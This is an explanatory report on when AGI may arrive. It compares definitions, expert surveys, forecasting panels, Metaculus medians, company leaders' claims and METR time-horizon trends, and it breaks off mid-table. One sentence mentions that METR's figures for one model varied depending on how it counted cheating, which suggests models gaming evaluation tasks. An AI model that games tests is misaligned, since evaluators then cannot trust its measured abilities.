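# When human-level general AI may arrive, and what recent progress in reasoning says about it

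## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, unlike systems that do a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies have published dates for its arrival that range from 2027 to after 2050. They disagree partly about how fast the technology will improve and partly about what counts as AGI. Two people who expect the same events can give dates decades apart if one means a machine that does office work and the other means a machine that can also install a kitchen.

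Forecasters use "AGI", or a substitute term, for at least four events. The least demanding is AI that matches people at cognitive tasks, meaning those people can do with a screen and a telephone. A much stricter version adds every physical task. Those who worry about what happens once AI can improve itself often watch for the automation of AI research, which could come before either. Economists tend to mean that machines have taken over paid work, which depends on wages, law and customers as well as on what machines can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted and people checked. It concludes that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement over dates. Colleagues with the same training and data still reach very different views.

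### The definitions in use

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes a tool that needs constant human supervision. The charter gives no percentage for "most" and does not specify whether work such as nursing and bricklaying counts. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

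Surveys of AI researchers mostly use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and here one label covers two thresholds. Müller and Bostrom, in an early survey, meant machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the largest surveys, mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical ones. (The idea that a general intelligence needs hands is an old one: Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that Marvin Minsky, in 1970, expected a machine that would grease a car as well as read Shakespeare.)

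Grace and colleagues also ask about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so this ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, yet the respondents' median dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in one place to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and in another to how the questions are framed. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would have adopted. Framing is therefore the better explanation, and neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

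Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast and earn scores for accuracy, needs criteria that a referee can check. It has two questions on the subject. An early wording of the easier one, which now concerns "weakly general AI", appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
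- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentence puzzles that turn on common sense;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be able to explain its reasoning on, say, an exam question, which rules out a combination of four specialist programs. The harder question, on the first "general AI", requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a broad examination of knowledge, solve a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and use a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person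 and with GPT-4.5, and took the AI for the human 73 per cent of the time. The two-hour test is harder because the judge has more time and is looking for mistakes.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of specialists who periodically answer questions about AI. Its definition of AGI, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), covers only non-physical work. A commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and on at least nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast the date when most of them will agree that such a system exists, which may differ from the date when it first exists.

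The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines milestones by the choices a company would make. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define the Automated Coder (AC) as the point where an AGI company, if forced to choose, would lay off all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for software engineering. The company could still gain a good deal from having both. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar test for research. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would prefer automated researchers with no humans to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group's highest milestone before superintelligence is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which it also calls "AGI". TED-AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually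 all cognitive tasks.

### Scores in place of a finishing line

All of these are thresholds that a system either meets or does not. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead grades systems by how they compare with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The lowest of these levels, "Emerging", is about that of an unskilled person, and the paper placed the chatbots of the day there. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The paper treats autonomy as a separate scale, because how much freedom people give a system differs from how able it is. The LEAP definition is close to the Expert level, with a price limit added.

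*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from test results. Ten abilities are worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A total of 100 is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's score as 58, which differs from the figure now in *A Definition of AGI*.) GPT-5 scored ten in both mathematics and reading and writing, and zero in storing long-term memories. Its total is now out of date and doesn't show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

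A list of abilities that psychologists fixed in advance has a clear merit, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), because nobody can quietly shorten it later to suit a favoured model. The same paper finds gaps. A system could have all ten abilities and still cope badly with unfamiliar conditions, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not make clear whether performance under careful prompting is enough. They also leave out autonomous agency, which OpenAI puts first. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they drop the six physical or sensory abilities in the human model, including touch and bodily coordination.

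Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding the scores because a system that scores 90 per cent for speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can retain nothing from one session to the next. In an arithmetic mean, a high score in one area makes up for a zero in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would reduce GPT-5's total to zero because of its single zero. That seems too harsh for a system that can work around a poor memory by consulting stored notes, but it shows how much the 57 depends on the formula.

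### One imagined system, many verdicts

Suppose a company sells a system that can do any job a person could do from home. It does each job better than nine out of ten professionals and costs half their wage, but it cannot control a robot.

| Definition | What it takes | Physical work? | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, autonomously | Unstated | Depends on the share of valuable work that is physical |
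| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | No |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four tests, one system | No | Almost certainly |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Long Turing test, examinations, coding, model assembly | Yes | No |
| LEAP panel | 90th-percentile professional, capped cost, on sale | No | Yes |
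| Automated Coder | Worth more to an AI company than all its human engineers | No | Very probably |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Preferable to the best human team without AI | No | Open |
| TED-AI | Level with top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| "Expert" (Morris and colleagues) | 90th percentile of skilled adults, wide range of tasks | No | Yes |
| 100 points (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult in ten abilities | No | Probably |

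The robot requirement explains most of the definitions the system fails to meet, but not TED-AI. It fails that one because some people in the top tenth of each profession are still better than it is. Whether it meets SAR is unclear, because a company could run many thousands of copies at once, and nobody knows how far numbers make up for a lack of brilliance in research. So a person who forecast "AGI by 2030" and saw this system go on sale in 2029 could be right or wrong depending entirely on the definition of AGI, which the headline probably left out.

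### Capability, deployment, transformation

The imagined system was already on sale, so it had passed the first of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. Capability existence begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment begins when people have built the system into widely used products and ways of working. The onset of societal transformation is when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they may be forecasting different stages.

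The time between stages is disputed. American factories that adopted electric power waited two to four decades for productivity gains across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and software needs no new factory floor. But popularity is weak evidence that the later stages will follow quickly, because opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital. AC and SAR belong to the first stage and could come about without the public knowing. The LEAP definition lies between the first and second stages because it requires commercial availability, so a system that a company kept for its own use would not satisfy it, however capable it was.

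### How to read a timeline

People in the field call this kind of forecast a timeline. It is a probability distribution over dates, although news reports usually reduce it to a single year. Here is an invented example that could apply to any milestone in the table above.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
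| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is in the middle of 2030. Either could be reported as this forecaster's date for AGI, but the forecaster also gives a 70 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2028, and a 25 per cent chance that it will arrive after 2035. Forecasts typically have a long late tail like this because there is a limit to how soon something can happen but not to how late. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of November 2030 for its harder question and a range from March 2028 to October 2036, which is more than twice as wide after the median as before it. An average date can't be calculated when a forecast includes some chance that AGI never arrives.

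A median can also move without any news about AI. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster removes the first row and scales up the rest, which moves the median from the middle to the end of 2030. A shift of that size is not evidence that progress has slowed.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose the invented table makes the same assumption, and its author thinks a slowdown 30 per cent likely, with only a 15 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if one happens. The overall chance of arrival by that date then falls from 55 to 43 per cent (0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 15), and the median moves beyond 2030. The LEAP panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80 per cent. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent, rather than 50. This figure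 is approximate because the medians of two separate answers do not multiply exactly.

### What strategic reasoning is

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions whose value depends on what other agents know, want and will do, often over many steps. In poker, for example, a player with a worthless hand might consider betting 100 into a pot of 100. If the opponent folds, the player wins 100; if the opponent calls, the player loses 100. If the opponent folds with probability *p*, the bet is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. This arithmetic is easy, but estimating *p* is hard because the player can't calculate it from their own cards. It depends on what the opponent believes, and it changes as the opponent learns how often the player bluffs.

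Mathematics and most programming have nothing like *p*. A proof's validity does not depend on who reads it, and a program's tests do not adapt to how its author thinks. The boundary is not sharp. Chess has an opponent, but both players see the whole board, so much of good play is calculation. Poker is an imperfect-information game, in which each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Breaking into a computer network is a programming problem until a defender responds, after which it is also a game against an opponent. Colleagues who must coordinate without full knowledge of each other's plans face the same kind of problem, even though they are not enemies.

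The definitions of AGI differ widely in how much of this ability they require. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires long planning, but in a world that never adapts to the player. A two-hour adversarial Turing test is a contest between a judge and a machine. To meet the LEAP definition, a system would have to outdo good negotiators, litigators and managers, whose work is largely anticipating other people. An Automated Coder could work with little of this ability.

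## Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms

The most direct way to get a timeline is to ask people. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI scientists, LEAP regularly surveys the same panel of specialists, and Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who wants to compete. Company leaders also volunteer dates. The answers range from "it already exists" to the twenty-second century. Part of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the question is worded and who is asked.

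### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. Its report on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

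The table shows the years by which respondents' combined forecasts give a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and of full automation of labour.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
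| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI, while the published paper on the 2023 survey implies it was 2060. Either way, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

The largest shift, 12 or 13 years, came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release in that interval is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the earlier surveys drew on two venues and the 2023 survey on six, so some of the shift could come from different people answering. The five-year shift from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because the team used the same six venues both times.

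A single forecast year also hides how much probability the respondents put on early dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, which is now very close, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

Critics have mostly attacked the response rate. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted its value because 85 per cent of those invited had ignored it, and researchers who don't worry about AI might never have opened it. AI Impacts replies that its invitations don't mention risk, that it pays participants about $50 each, and that 15 per cent is respectable for a mailing of this size. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 per cent. AI Impacts' own response rate then fell to 10 per cent in the 2024 round, which strengthens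 the objection somewhat.

The biases identified so far, though, would mostly make the forecast dates too late. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84 per cent of the average rate, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples. These staff see the newest systems first and may well expect shorter timelines. People who work on AI safety probably bias the dates in the other direction, since AI Impacts thinks they reply more often than most, but only about a tenth of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. A representative sample might have given a date a little before 2042.

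### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns its respondents to groups that get different versions of its questions, so the survey also tests the effect of wording. If two large groups give very different answers, the difference must come from the question's wording.

The question comes in two forms. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach given levels, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent. In the "fixed-years" version, they are given dates and supply the probabilities. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve both ways. The invented forecaster in the previous section, for instance, could say "mid-2030" when asked for the 50 per cent date, or "55 per cent" when asked about the end of 2030. But AI Impacts has found since its first survey that people give later forecasts in the fixed-years version.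 Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, which is as large as the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The reason for this is unclear. Perhaps people with no firm view about the next twenty years give a low probability to express doubt, while people who must name a 50 per cent date choose one within a lifetime. If so, neither answer reflects much thought about AI. AI Impacts keeps each respondent on one version of the question throughout and combines the results, so the headline year falls between two sets of answers that disagree.

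In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are 69 years apart. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, allows for only a slight delay from costs and legal constraints, far less than 69 years. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that some participants answered about HLMI and others about full automation. The gap therefore doesn't show that any individual gave contradictory answers, though the commentator thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the result "full of contradictions".

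The two sets of questions differ in setup as well as definition. People in the HLMI group were told to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. People in the other group first estimated when machines could take over several particular occupations, then considered all occupations together. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and AI researchers may find it easier to imagine a job that machines could not take over for a century. The gap between the two groups' forecasts narrowed from more than 100 years in 2022 to 56 in the 2024 survey, but it is still more than three times the 18-year wait for HLMI itself.

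One response is to pool the two forecasts instead of choosing between them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, does this by treating both questions as attempts to ask about the same event. The pooled forecast gives a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The reanalysis recommends quoting both points, or at least the range between them, instead of a median. This 55-year range reflects the respondents' collective beliefs more fairly than 2047 or 2116 alone, but it is less precise than it may look, because averaging the answers to two questions can't reveal which one people understood as intended.

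None of the AI Impacts respondents had used the systems of 2026. In a later poll, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training. Of the researchers, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years.

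So two-thirds think AGI is here or at most five years away. The definition is much easier to meet than that of HLMI, and with 103 respondents the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. In the same sample, 52.4 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must believe both that AGI exists or will within five years and that it needs a breakthrough. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, but others may not have compared their two answers.

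### The LEAP panel

A panel avoids one weakness of repeated surveys because its organisers can follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute began questioning its expert panel, LEAP, in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists, technologists, and people from industry and policy research. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually well in past tournaments and need not know much about AI.

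Its eighth round of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Multiplying by 0.8, as in the earlier calculation for 2050, gives the overall chances.

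| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | about 80% |

The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50 per cent. For that to happen, the middle column must reach 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If probability accumulates evenly between those years, the overall median falls in about 2057 or 2058. News reports that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI therefore put it seven or eight years earlier than the experts' own estimates imply.

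Even 2057 is approximate, because a panel's median probability and its median year may come from different people. Suppose that a panel has three members:

- Ana is 95 per cent sure that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, her median is 2035, with a 90 per cent chance by 2050.
- Ben is 80 per cent sure, but his median is 2070, with only a 20 per cent chance by 2050.
- Chloe gives AGI a 30 per cent chance, and her median is 2050.

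The median probability is 80 per cent and the median year is 2050, so the calculation above would again give 40 per cent by 2050. Their actual overall probabilities for that date are about 86 per cent for Ana, 16 for Ben and 15 for Chloe, so the median is 16 per cent. Real panels are larger and may be less lopsided, but measuring the shortcut's error would still require the individual answers.

The forecasts are also harder to interpret because panellists predict their colleagues' eventual verdict, and the institute itself once misreported such a prediction. In an early round, the average expert thought that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that events most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance that the scenario would occur, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats that version in a summary of the panel's findings.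 *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restored the original wording after readers objected.

The two statements can mean very different things. A panellist who is certain that rapid progress won't happen, but expects 23 per cent of colleagues to think it has, would answer 23 per cent. So would one who sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and expects everyone to recognise it. The AGI question is less exposed to this problem because it requires a majority to agree, so a few eccentric colleagues can't settle it. But it adds a delay if panellists are slow to concede that the threshold has been passed.

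The panel's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years on when AGI will arrive. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, but it does report when each of the three groups expects AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Knowledge of AI alone can't explain this ordering, because the superforecasters, who were chosen for their general forecasting record, expected the fastest progress.

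The institute also tracks how its panellists' views change. It asked them to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity, a technology of the century, at level 8 and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals stayed within one level of their first answer after nine months of rapid technical progress.

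Averages hide wide disagreement among the experts. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the quarter with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected 10 per cent.

LEAP's panel puts AGI in 2050 or later, while AI Impacts respondents put HLMI in 2042. This order is surprising because LEAP's AGI needs no robots and can cost five times as much as a human worker, so it should come first. LEAP's members answered 16 months later, too, with better AI systems to look at. They include economists and policy researchers, who may doubt that ability in a laboratory will become competence in every occupation. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale and a majority to agree, which adds time.

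### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part. They can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's medians can respond to news within days, whereas a survey may take almost two years to appear. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on the platform fell from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, even under criteria that include robotics. The table shows forecasts for the site's easier question, on "weakly general AI", and its harder one, which also requires a robot.

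| Reading | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | – | about 50 years away |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2025 | – | about 2030 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | – | November 2030 |

Between 2025 and July 2026, the median for the harder question moved about two years later, but by late October it had returned to 2030. OpenAI released its Astra model between July and late October, which may have caused the move back. However, forecasters do not have to give their reasons, and a median can also shift because different people are taking part.

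By contrast, the median forecast for the easier question was 2028 just before ChatGPT appeared and still 2028 in the summer of 2026. Forecasters now expect the robot and the tougher examinations to follow about four years after a system passes the four tests, compared with 12 years in the earlier forecasts.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect its harder milestone roughly 20 years before LEAP's forecasters expect AGI, even though the Metaculus milestone includes a physical task. Its criteria are finite, so engineers could in principle prepare a system for each part of the test, while LEAP's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation. Self-selection probably contributes as well. People who volunteer to forecast AGI tend to take it seriously already, and a points system can't correct for that quickly when the question may stay open for years. LEAP's superforecasters also have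 long experience of scored forecasting, yet they chose 2047 when answering a differently worded question.

### Company leaders

People who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger's summary of LEAP contrasts the panel with leaders at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that some leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

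Their actual statements are looser than such summaries imply. In a September 2024 essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence, a more advanced stage than AGI, might be a few thousand days away, though it could take longer. Three thousand days would run to December 2032. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, or might take much longer. Readers can easily mistake that early date for his central estimate. In March 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. None of the three gave a median for an agreed definition. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted in September 2026 that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era.

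Leaders of AI companies have information that survey respondents lack. They see models months before release, know which methods have failed and decide how much to spend on the next model. This should make them better judges of the next year or two, but it helps less with forecasts for 2035, which depend on obstacles nobody has met yet. Their forecasts are also partly plans, since a chief executive who expects AGI by 2030 can direct money and staff towards achieving it.

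AI company leaders also have a strong interest in predicting that AGI is near. Such predictions help a company attract investors and recruit researchers, and a leader who is wrong by five years faces few consequences. Yet commercial promotion doesn't explain everything they say. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and Altman told staff that he was open to slowing OpenAI down. Someone who cared only about sales would have reason to avoid such remarks, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. It is sensible to treat leaders' specific claims about unreleased systems as informative and to give their round-number dates for AGI much less weight.

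### How much weight the answers can bear

No group has a record of predicting AGI correctly, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues identify the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. Forecasts about AI over a few months or years can be scored, but skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to a question about 2050. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that its respondents' figures are rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts. It defends them by arguing that governments have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI anyway, and that many informed guesses are better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

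Sarma and colleagues are more confident about the direction of change, because forecasts from surveys, platforms and mathematical models have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods are probably less independent than this suggests, since many AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters and panel members read the same announcements and published timelines. If a new chatbot impresses all of them, their forecasts will move together whether or not it brings AGI much closer.

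The HLMI date moved earlier in all three intervals between AI Impacts surveys, which may mean that respondents kept reacting too little to news. A forecaster who expects to adopt an earlier date next year ought to adopt it now, so revisions should not follow a predictable direction. The other explanation is that the news surprised respondents in the same direction each time, and three moves are too few to tell which is right. If respondents were under-reacting, the 2042 date is likely to move earlier again in the next survey. However, the Metaculus median has recently moved in both directions, which shows that the trend towards earlier dates can reverse.

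Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms do establish the range of informed opinion. A substantial minority of specialists take seriously the possibility of AGI within ten or fifteen years, while many others think it will take several decades. Experts therefore do not agree that AGI is imminent, though company executives are not the only people who expect it soon. The best evidence of changes in opinion comes from asking roughly the same people the same questions over time. By that standard, the five-year shift in the HLMI forecast between the last two AI Impacts surveys deserves more attention than the forecast year of 2042 itself.

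## Trends in measured ability: task length and combined benchmark scores

Besides surveying what people expect, researchers can estimate a date by measuring what successive AI models can do and extending the trend. This requires a scale that suits both weak and strong models, which a single test rarely provides. According to Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models usually get nearly everything right soon after researchers write a test, and nobody can compare scores on the harder replacement with scores on the original.

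METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gets round this by ranking tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI).

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes at 50 per cent success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates with new results, sets out the method:

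1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. Each model attempts the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. It gets six attempts at each task (about eight in earlier tests, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*).
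3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The model's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. METR also reports where it crosses 80 per cent.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

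The curve in step 3 has this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half whatever the value of b. Suppose, for simplicity, that b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The model then succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes.

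The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest, writing software that processes payments in several currencies and time zones without duplicating any. It took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with that last third.

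### The results so far

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Before |
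| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range | After |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

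In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the correction lowers recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 256 minutes, about a third of a doubling lower.

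METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, but did not consider them robust. It then changed the test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of measurements. The new tasks include some that are far longer than before and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

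How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models and tasks METR includes.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The table shows that the trend has become faster, probably because of the reasoning training that companies adopted in 2024. The newer tasks also give a shorter doubling time for the same period, except in the top row, where METR reused its original values for the oldest models instead of retesting them. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the originals. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well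 as on how fast AI is improving.

### Extending the line to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, so the horizon must double 3.8 times to reach one working month.

| Doubling time | Time from February 2026 | Date reached |
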